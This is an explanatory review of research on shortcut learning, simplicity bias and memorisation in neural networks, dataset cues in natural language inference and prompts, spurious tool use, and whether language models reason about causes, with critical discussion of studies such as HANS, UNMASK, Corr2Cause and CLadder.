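Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature noisy, so that it allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, and left each complex feature perfectly predictive. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored 94 to 95 per cent on new examples, so here the bias lowered accuracy even when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. A wide search over training settings did not help.

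In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such results rest on partly artificial data, because nobody has a general definition of a feature. Photographs and sentences do not come with a list of features ranked by the number of cuts each one needs. The experiments show that the bias can be total, but they do not show how strong it is in ordinary data.

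### Memorising the exceptions

In the noisy experiment, the networks reached between 98 and 99.9 per cent accuracy on the training data, while the simple feature alone allowed only 95 per cent. They had fitted most of the exceptions, presumably by memorising them, without learning the complex features. The model in the worked example could not memorise exceptions because it had only two weights.

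Bayat and colleagues studied what happens when a model can memorise its training examples. They gave each example some random values of its own, unrelated to the label. Without these values, a linear model first used the cue and then moved to the intended feature to get the minority right, as in the worked example. With them, it fitted each minority example using that example's random values. The training loss went to zero, so training no longer pushed the model towards the intended feature, and the model kept following the cue on new examples. They prove that this happens under certain conditions on the size of the cue and the number of random values. Training is therefore not guaranteed to find the intended feature eventually if the model has room to memorise.

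In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA. They gave small groups more weight, so that each group counted equally in the loss. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6 per cent of the test examples in its worst group. The widest networks were overparameterised, meaning that they had more parameters than they needed to fit every training example. They fitted all the training examples but misclassified more than 60 per cent of the test examples in their worst group, although their average error was lower than the narrowest network's.

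Sagawa and colleagues explain this by a preference for solutions that memorise fewer examples, which can be checked against the settings of one of their simulations. It had 3,000 training examples, of which 10 per cent were in the minority. A rule based on the nearly noiseless cue is wrong on those 300, so a large model has to memorise them. A rule based on the intended features is wrong on about 16 per cent of all examples, because those features are noisy. That leaves about 476 to memorise, more than with the cue. With equal groups the cue would leave 1,500 exceptions, and in that case they found that larger models did better on the worst group. They prove the same point for a linear version, in which each memorised example increases the size of the weights and training settles on the smallest weights that fit every example.

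Sagawa and colleagues found that, under ordinary training, models of every size had poor results on the worst group. Increasing model size did harm only when small groups had extra weight. People sometimes omit this condition when they cite the work for the claim that larger models rely more on shortcuts.

### When memorising is necessary

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives an argument in favour of memorising. He calls a label memorised if the model gets the example right when it is in the training set and probably would not otherwise:

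mem(i) = P(right on example i | trained with i) − P(right on example i | trained without i).

Vitaly Feldman models each category as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as a species of bird seen from a particular angle, whose frequencies have a long tail. A training set of n examples will contain many subpopulations only once. Some of these single examples are outliers that will hardly ever recur, so memorising them gains nothing. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, and memorising such an example improves predictions for the whole subpopulation. A learner can't tell the two kinds apart from a single example, so it has to memorise both to get the benefit of the useful ones.

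Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not memorising rare examples, using 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17 per cent of the examples are singletons, the only examples of their item. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable, which is about 15 per cent with ten equally common categories. The added error is negligible if few subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Memorising a wrong label does harm if the subpopulation has plenty of other examples from which to infer the right one.

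Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found that image networks memorise training examples that raise accuracy on similar-looking test images, along with outliers and mislabelled examples. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the theory to language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts its results as support. The survey warns that the benefit of memorisation may vanish when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features.

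Feldman agrees with Sagawa and colleagues that large networks fit rare examples by memorising them, but they disagree about whether this helps with other rare examples. In Feldman's model, a memorised example helps with the rest of its subpopulation. In the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analyse, it helps with no other examples, because the network fits it using random details that no other example shares.

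Memorising exceptions helps with some material but not all. Nobody can work out from the rules of English that the plural of "ox" is "oxen", so a learner has to memorise it, and will then get it right in every later sentence about oxen. A cow on a beach is an exception only for a learner that identifies cows by the grass around them. Memorising one such photograph by its pattern of pebbles won't help that learner recognise a cow on another beach, whereas learning the animal's shape would have worked for both.

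The two accounts lead to conflicting advice. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger penalties on large weights, which make memorising harder, improved worst-group results in large models, but Feldman's theory predicts that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy most on rare subpopulations. To choose between them, a developer would need to know whether a rare group follows a rule that the model could have learned, and a long-tailed collection of text surely contains groups of both kinds. A later section covers training methods that protect minority groups.

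### How far this applies to language models

Most of these experiments used small networks with two or ten categories and many passes over the data. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) notes that developers often limit language-model training to one or two passes, partly because of evidence that memorising harms performance on new problems. A model that sees most of its text only once or twice is unlikely to reach zero loss on every example, so what Sagawa and colleagues found in models that memorise their training data may not apply to pretraining as a whole. The slow learning in the worked example looks more relevant, because pretraining stops long before the model has had time to learn the rare patterns.

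The evidence on memorising in language models is mixed. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* lists findings that link it to worse results on new problems in logic, mathematics and programming, but also cites Du and colleagues (2025), who found that memorising wrong labels did not harm factual reasoning. Badhe and colleagues cite work by Barron and White in which models with little capacity learned rules instead of facts, while larger ones stored facts and became worse at applying rules to new cases.

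Badhe and colleagues also use "gradient starvation" more loosely, for the weak training signal that a rare fact receives, which many updates from other text then overwrite. In the experiments above, the neglected feature was often present in every example, and the network failed to learn it because another feature had already accounted for the label. A rare fact may have no such competitor and be poorly learned only because it is rare, in which case more copies of it should help.

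A recent experiment suggests that a cue's frequency does not alone determine whether a language model relies on it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could search the web or run Python code. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from searching, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from code. In one version, every factual question began with a line that looked like a web-index label. When they later put that line in front of school mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40.1 per cent of them, compared with 0.9 per cent without the line. Accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0 and 84.4 per cent, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the change in tool use.

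The reverse arrangement, with lines that suggested Python code in front of the mathematics problems, produced no comparable habit on factual questions, although the cue was just as frequent and reliable. Yang and colleagues note that the model had improved steadily on the factual questions during training and hardly at all on the mathematics. The cue's meaning also mattered, since code-like lines in front of the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 percentage points. The experiment covered only two tasks and a handful of cues, so it cannot establish how general the link between competence and shortcut learning is.

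## Shortcuts found in language models

Much of the evidence for shortcuts in language models comes from one task, natural language inference. The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The task seems to require understanding both sentences, and researchers can easily edit one of them to see whether the answer changes.

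### Cues in hand-written datasets

The standard datasets for natural language inference, SNLI and MultiNLI, contain hypotheses that paid workers wrote to fit a given label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It gave the right label for about 67 per cent of SNLI and 53 per cent of MultiNLI, compared with about a third for guessing. The workers' wording contained patterns that hinted at the label, which the paper calls annotation artefacts. For example, workers who had to contradict a sentence often negated it, so "no" and "never" became cues for contradiction.

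A classifier given only the hypothesis has to use such cues. Its score shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model given both sentences might not use it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested models that were given both. They suspected that these models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, and built HANS, a shifted test with many cases where that rule fails. For instance, "The actor encouraged the lawyer" uses only words from "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" but doesn't follow from it. Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did very poorly.

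In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report results for their own copies of BERT and RoBERTa, both given the same training on MultiNLI. BERT scored about 84 per cent on MultiNLI and 52.4 per cent on HANS, where guessing gets 50. RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, scored 74.5 per cent on HANS.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT on a task where it reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two assumptions connects them. BERT scored 77 per cent, three points below untrained people. But "not" and a few other words appeared more often in the right assumption than in the wrong one. When Niven and Kao added a copy of every problem with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that no word favoured either choice, BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

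### Cues in the prompt

Larger language models can learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, without further training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, showed that these models can learn a shortcut in the same way. The researchers gave GPT-2 and OPT models four labelled reviews and added "This is a shortcut." to those with one of the two labels. They then added the sentence to new reviews whose correct label was the other one. The accuracy of OPT-13B on one set of film reviews fell from 96.0 to 62.3 per cent. For the large version of GPT-2, adding a common word instead lowered accuracy on another set from 63.5 to 22.0 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the word pushed the model towards the wrong label.

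Two control runs support this reading. Accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points when the extra text was only in the prompt's examples, and by less than 4 points when it was only in the test reviews. The large drops occurred only when the same text was in both.

It is less clear that the models made a mistake. If every negative example ends with the same odd sentence, that sentence predicts the label as well as the sentiment does, and nothing in the examples shows which rule is intended, as with the stars and moons.

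Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more prone to such shortcuts, and the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* by Song, Li and colleagues (2024) cites several studies with the same finding. But the OPT results are mixed. The largest model lost the most accuracy on two of the three review sets when the word was added, but when the sentence was added, it lost 35 points on product reviews, compared with 49 to 59 for the smaller models.

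### What thinking changed

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) combined parts of HANS with tests of three other cues to make the Shortcut Suite. They asked each model either for an answer alone or for step-by-step reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4, the strongest model they tested. The HANS rows cover only cases where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

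| Test | Example or change | Answer only | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI questions | none | 85.6% | 81.3% |
| HANS, shared words | "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" / "The actor encouraged the lawyer" | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HANS, unbroken run of words | "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" / "The senators contacted the artists" | 73.5% | 61.3% |
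| HANS, complete clause | "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" / "The student waited" | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Negation | A truism such as "and green is not red" added to the hypothesis | 54.3% | 58.3% |
| Repetition | A truism such as "and red is red" added five times | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| Style | Premise rewritten in Biblical English | 70.0% | 69.3% |

Thinking improved GPT-4's performance with clauses but worsened it with runs of words. It also changed how model size affected Llama 3's scores on the clause test. Without thinking, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 11.1 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 40.1 per cent. With thinking, they scored 71.6 and 68.6 per cent respectively.

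The text a model generates before its answer can contain the shortcut itself. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Google's Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers" restated the premise, although it was the manager who recommended them.

Some of the lowest scores are weak evidence that a model relies on a particular cue. On the clause test, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model got 0.8 per cent of the misleading cases right and 95.9 per cent of the others, so it was answering "entailment" almost every time. Yuan and colleagues found that it also favoured that answer on ordinary questions.

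### Shortcut or sensitivity to wording

A model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt even when no cue is involved. Song and colleagues mention that changing "Passage: text" to "Passage text" can make performance unstable. They classify this as an "instinctive" shortcut because the preference doesn't come from the prompt's examples. Under this report's definition, it is ordinary sensitivity to wording rather than a shortcut, since a missing colon doesn't usually accompany any particular answer.

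A shortcut depends on a learned link between a cue and an answer, and it pushes the model towards that answer. Let k be the answer or action that accompanied the cue in training. For a question whose right answer stays the same with or without the cue, the effect to measure is

[P(k | cue) − P(k | no cue)] after training with the link, minus the same difference after training without it.

In the tool-use experiment by Yang and colleagues, the web-index label raised needless searching on school mathematics by 39.2 percentage points after training that linked the label to searching. The increase was 1.4 points after the same training without the link, and 0.1 points before the training. The learned link therefore accounts for nearly 38 of the 39.2 points.

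Outsiders can't retrain GPT-4 on data that lacks a suspected link, so they must infer shortcuts from the direction of its errors. In the Shortcut Suite, adding a truism with "not" lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 31 points, and the model answered "contradiction" more often, as expected if it used negation as a shortcut. But repeating a truism without negation also lowered accuracy, by 18 points. The comparison is rough because the repeated text was longer and appeared in different places, but distraction by irrelevant text probably accounts for part of the 31-point drop. Accuracy also depends on how probable the right answer is as a piece of text, which a later section covers.

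### Sentence patterns tied to topics

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) looks for a subtler cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence, defined as its sequence of parts of speech. If questions built like "Where is Paris located?" are nearly always about geography, a model may learn to treat the pattern itself as a sign of the topic. One model still answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern.

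To control the link between sentence pattern and kind of fact, the researchers trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts with altered sentences, including some that put a fact about a country into the pattern for genres. The table gives the share of correct answers.

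| Sentence in the test | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Same pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Same pattern, random words | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Same meaning, new pattern | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Pattern of another kind of fact | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The last two rows help distinguish a shortcut from sensitivity to wording. The largest model lost 10 points when the pattern was unfamiliar and 54 when it was tied to another kind of fact, so that link accounted for most of the loss. The smallest model lost 40 points from rephrasing alone, so unfamiliar wording could explain most of its 51-point loss. The row for random words also shows that the Paris example is unusual, since most nonsense sentences with the right pattern did not produce the right answer.

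The design may make the models' errors look worse than they were. Shaib and colleagues worded every sentence as a neutral association so that the words wouldn't reveal the topic. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. Only the sentence's pattern then indicates which kind of fact the user wants, so it is reasonable for a model to respond to the genre pattern with something other than a country.

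They next tested models as released, using FlanV2, a training collection that puts examples into a fixed set of prompt templates. They tried each example with every template and counted a template as belonging to the example's domain if the model answered correctly, and as foreign to it otherwise. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. In labeling the sentiment of tweets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 0.85 with the domain's own templates and 0.48 with foreign ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, scored 1.00 and 0.44.

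This procedure cannot establish a link between grammatical pattern and topic. It sorts templates by whether the model succeeded with them, and the model would tend to do worse again on slightly changed versions of those it had failed, whatever the reason for the failure. By the study's own criteria, a model that relies on grammatical patterns should also do well when antonyms or random words fill the domain's own templates. OLMo-2 scored only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words, so it seems more likely to be relying on particular words.

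Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model, unlike OLMo-2, had trained on FlanV2. They also found that borrowed templates could change whether a model refused a request, so wording affects more than factual accuracy. The experiment with planted patterns is better evidence for the shortcut. It shows what models can learn from a perfect link, but it doesn't measure how often they learn such shortcuts from ordinary text.

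### Agents that call the wrong tool

A shortcut can also affect what a model does before it answers. Besides the web-index label, Yang and colleagues tested a cue that had no obvious connection to searching, which was an instruction to put the final answer between two tags. In training, this instruction appeared with every factual question and no mathematics problem. When they later added it to hard mathematics problems, the share of problems on which the model searched the web rose from 1.7 to 23.4 per cent.

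On school mathematics, the rise in searches was smaller, from zero to 9.5 per cent, but accuracy fell from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent. Accuracy had barely changed with the web-index label. Accuracy fell by more than searches rose, so needless searching may not be the only cause of the fall.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the tag instruction accompanied the search task in training.

| Training examples with the cue that were search tasks | Rise in searches on hard mathematics, in percentage points |
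|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

They interpret the drop between 80 and 70 per cent as a possible threshold. The worked example in the previous section has no such threshold, because the weight on the cue declines smoothly as the cue becomes less reliable. Each row comes from a single training run of 30 steps, so the position of the drop, and perhaps its sharpness, could change with another run. If further runs confirm the result, it is mildly reassuring, because few accidental cues in a varied training set would be right 80 per cent of the time.

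Training had not penalized needless searches. In another version of the training, a second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call incurred a penalty half the size of the reward for a correct answer. The trained model then searched on at most 0.3 per cent of mathematics problems, with or without the cue, and stayed about as accurate. It may still respond to the cue elsewhere, because a model that had learned never to search on mathematics would get the same score. All the runs used one model, Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters.

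### Finding cues and editing them out

In most of these experiments, researchers planted a cue or already suspected one. Ravuru and Srivastava set out to find cues that nobody had listed, and to check whether a trained classifier uses them. Their method, UNMASK, has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any example. For MultiNLI it made 625 proposals.
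2. The program removes duplicates and faulty code, which left 172 patterns. It tests whether each one goes with a particular label, repeats the test on separate data, and keeps the best ten.
3. It looks at the minority group, where the pattern is present but the label is a different one, and checks whether the classifier still leans towards the usual label.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same. The code from the first step confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the answer.

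The rewritten example is a counterfactual edit. Suppose the premise is "The café was full all day" and the hypothesis is "There were no customers". Changing the hypothesis to "The café stood empty" removes the negation word and leaves the contradiction. A classifier that compares the meanings should be about as confident as before, whereas one that relies on "no" should become less sure. UNMASK measures

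Δp = P(usual label | edited example) − P(usual label | original example)

and treats the pattern as a shortcut if the average falls by more than a set margin and the fall is statistically significant. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The table shows five of them.

| Pattern | Usual label | Average Δp, in percentage points | Classifiers found to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
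| More than two words in common | Entailment | −15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | −11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.4 | Neither |

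The pattern in the last row had the strongest statistical link to its label of all ten. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as proof that a model does not necessarily use a strong link in the data. The principle is sound, but this is a weak example. The average shift was close to that for negation words, and the pattern occurs in only 1 per cent of contradictions, so the test may have had too few cases.

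The results on sentiment are more convincing. Words such as "superb" and "stupid" strongly predicted whether a film review was positive or negative, but editing them out while preserving the sentiment shifted BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. None of the 13 patterns tested counted as a shortcut. Sentiment words express the opinion that the label records, and BERT evidently recognised the same opinion in other words.

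On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the method showed that both classifiers relied on mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation. Removing racial or ethnic terms lowered BERT's predicted probability of "toxic" by 48.5 percentage points. RoBERTa's better pretraining had helped it on HANS but did not help here. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.7 per cent, compared with 59.0 per cent for BERT.

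Derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect on CivilComments, 66.8 points for BERT. Calling these words a misleading cue is odd, since insults are part of what makes many comments toxic.

The method also depends on the quality of the edits. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right label. An edit may change other things along with the pattern, and GPT-4o removes all the patterns in an example together, so the measured shift may exaggerate the effect of each. The method can't find cues that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as a tone or a topic.

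### Newer models on the older tests

GPT-4's perfect score on the misleading word-overlap cases in HANS is the clearest example of a later model passing a test that BERT failed. HANS had been public since 2019, so GPT-4 may have been trained on its sentences. But memorisation seems an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 missed over a quarter of the misleading cases in another part of HANS.

Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, did well on one of the two main tasks that Shaib and colleagues used. On inference questions with synonyms in the templates, it scored 0.84 with templates from the same domain and 0.81 with templates from other domains, while GPT-4o fell from 0.44 to 0.21. Shaib and colleagues suspect that Llama had memorised the material. Its results on tweets were erratic, and it scored higher with random words than with synonyms.

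None of these studies tested the most capable models of 2026, and Shaib and colleagues deliberately left out models trained to think before answering. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are therefore poor estimates of how often current models take the same shortcuts. The results of the planted-cue experiments depend less on the particular model, because those experiments test how training creates a shortcut. However, nobody has repeated the tool-use experiment at a larger scale.

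## Whether language models learn causes or correlations

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely stay at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's programs learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Doctors who used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk.

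Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a new model on the records of 14,199 patients from that project. The model predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.857, and gave asthma a negative risk score. It also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. The model showed each feature's contribution separately, so a doctor could spot the asthma score and delete it. The project's neural networks did not allow this. They were the most accurate models, but the project's researchers chose not to use them on patients.

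### Pearl's three levels

The records listed 46 features of each patient but not whether the patient received intensive care, so the link between asthma and survival could have had several causes. Patients with asthma may have survived more often because they were given intensive care. Caruana (2017) said in a talk that asthmatics also often go to the doctor sooner. The same link would appear in the records if asthma itself protected patients, and only then would it be safe to send them home because they had asthma.

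The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that 90 per cent of asthmatic patients and 20 per cent of other patients go to intensive care, where 5 per cent of each group die. The rest get ordinary care, where 30 per cent of the asthmatic patients and 12.5 per cent of the others die. Apart from asthma, only chance affects which care a patient gets.

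At the level of association, one asks what a patient's asthma indicates about the risk of death in the hospital as it is:

P(death | asthma) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075

P(death | no asthma) = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.11.

Intervention concerns what would happen if someone changed the treatment, and Pearl marks that change with "do". P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)) is 0.30, compared with 0.125 for patients without asthma, so the ranking reverses. In a real hospital, doctors would also send the sickest patients to intensive care, so the death rate among those who got ordinary care would understate the rate if everybody got it.

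A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if a past case had gone differently, such as whether an asthmatic patient who survived under intensive care would have died under ordinary care. Death rates of 30 per cent under ordinary care and 5 per cent under intensive care only show that the probability is between (0.30 − 0.05)/0.95 and 0.30/0.95, or 26 and 32 per cent. Even a perfect trial could not narrow this range, because no patient gets both treatments.

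### Why text is a special case

A model trained only on the hospital's records would learn associations between features and deaths. Text also contains information about causes. A medical journal may report a trial in which researchers assigned treatments at random, and a textbook may state that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Predicting the next word in such passages requires some knowledge of what interventions do, even though training only compares predicted words with actual ones. The story of the asthma rule is also on the web, so a language model can explain the mistake without working it out.

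*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues against crediting models with causal understanding. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) summarises the objection as a claim that models recite causal knowledge from their training data. A model that only recited such knowledge would answer familiar causal questions correctly and fail on those that nobody had written about. To test this, researchers need problems whose answers a model can't have picked up from text.

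### Working out causes from correlations

Jin and colleagues built a set of such problems, called Corr2Cause. In each one, a model is given the correlations among up to six variables with names like A and B, is told that there are no hidden variables, and has to decide whether a causal claim follows. Suppose that A, B and C all correlate with one another, but A and C are independent once B is known. Three structures fit these facts: A causes B, which causes C; C causes B, which causes A; or B causes both A and C. A causes B in only one of them, so the claim that A causes B doesn't follow. If A and C are instead independent of each other but each correlates with B, the only structure that fits is one where A and C both cause B, so the claim follows.

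The main score is F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of a model's "it follows" answers that are right, and recall is the share of valid claims that the model identifies. Of the 17 models tested in 2023, the best scored 33.4 and GPT-4 scored 29.1. Jin and colleagues compare these scores with random guessing, which gets 20.4. A stronger baseline is to answer "it follows" every time. Because about 15 per cent of the test claims are valid, this gets 26.4, only 2.7 points below GPT-4.

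Training on more than 200,000 Corr2Cause examples raised the best model's score to 94.7. The model, a version of RoBERTa, scored only 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims, and 67.9 when they renamed A, B and C as Z, Y and X. Neither change affected the correct answers, so the model had learned to rely heavily on the wording of the examples, as models did with the dataset cues in the previous section.

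Later results were much better. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024), five models improved when the prompts took them through a standard causal discovery algorithm one question at a time, and the results persisted when the problems were reworded and the variables renamed. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave the same algorithm to models that reason before answering. Splitting the steps over four prompts instead of putting them all in one raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 66.3 to 83.8 and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 64.6 to 79.8. Because the prompts supplied the method, these scores do not show that either model would have chosen it unaided. But a system that could only repeat causal facts could not have applied the method to variables called A and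 B. Both models date from early 2025, and the research on 2026 models described below uses other tests.

### Familiar tasks with a change

Another way to separate reasoning from repetition is to alter a task that is common in text. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. GPT-4 and the other models had some success on the altered versions but did consistently worse than on the usual ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered it by up to 65 per cent.

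These tests provide little direct evidence about whether models learn causes. They show that models from 2023 and 2024 applied procedures such as addition less generally than their scores on the familiar versions suggested. The models may still have known the procedures but carried them out less reliably in an unusual setting, as people who can add in base 10 do in base 9. The scores also do not show how often a 2026 model would fail.

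### A causal test with its own shortcuts

CLadder is a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. A typical question describes a causal structure, gives some probabilities and asks whether one thing makes another more likely. Since anyone can generate new questions, memorising old ones should not help. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 94.7 per cent of 9,866 newly generated questions correctly when it could reason before answering.

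They then trained a random forest, an older type of classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. These included whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether words such as "increase" appeared. The classifier was right 87 per cent of the time. In questions about the average effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the answer, even when the question contains seven probabilities.

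Clarke and colleagues also removed the causal structure and the background from the questions, which lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They conclude that the models most likely rely on patterns learned from CLadder questions on the web.

Their results by type of question fit this explanation less well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

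| Questions | Random forest | GPT-5.5, answer only | GPT-5.5, with thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Two causes of a shared effect | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactuals without chance | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

The questions in the third row ask whether one cause of a shared effect influences the other cause. It never does, so the answer depends only on whether the question is phrased with a "not". These should be the easiest questions for a model that had learned CLadder's patterns, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got three in ten wrong. On the counterfactuals in the last row, the forest did no better than chance, while both thinking models were right about 94 per cent of the time, so surface features of the kind given to the forest cannot explain their accuracy.

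The experiments that removed information are also less decisive than they look, because the answers to some CLadder questions follow from the causal structure alone. A model that reasoned correctly would still score above chance without being given the probabilities.

A second test used *CounterBench* (2025), which asks counterfactual questions about variables with abstract names. Every OpenAI model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, where chance is 50. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1. Clarke and colleagues accept that the language models were therefore probably not using the same features as the forest. It is odd that thinking and several generations of progress made no difference. The prompt may have contributed to the low scores. Clarke and colleagues call it a "one-word prompt", which presumably means that it asked for a one-word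 answer.

CLadder scores are therefore poor evidence that a model reasons about causes, but the study does not establish what the models do instead. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) reports that small models trained on causal tasks still performed well on shifted and noisy data. Clarke and colleagues object that similar gains can come from shortcuts, a possibility that Chen, Chen and Lu did not investigate. *CausalFlip* (2026) has a more promising test design because it includes questions with opposite causal structures, which makes it harder to score well by matching words.

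### Signs of causal knowledge

The best-known positive results come from *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when asked which of two named quantities causes the other, and 92 per cent of the time on a set of counterfactual questions. The first score is open to the objection that the model was repeating its training text, since many texts state that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. Even so, a reliably repeated answer is as useful as a derived one to someone who wants to know the direction of the effect.

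*Emergent World Representations* (2022) provides better evidence that predicting sequences can produce more than a store of phrases. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. They then trained separate classifiers that successfully read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. This showed only that the information was present, so the researchers altered the activity to match a different position. The model's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board, which showed that the network was using its record of the board to predict moves.

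Othello is an unusually favourable case because its rules have no exceptions and the list of moves completely determines the position. A patient's notes leave out most of what is happening in the patient's body, so the result cannot be assumed to carry over to medical text.

### The theorem of Richens and Everitt

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt asked what an agent must know to make good decisions under many changes to its environment. Each change is an intervention on one or more variables, and the agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best achievable. They proved that if an agent has zero regret under a large enough set of such changes, the causal structure and probabilities of everything that matters to its reward can be worked out from its choices. If the regret is small but not zero, an approximate version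 can be worked out from those choices.

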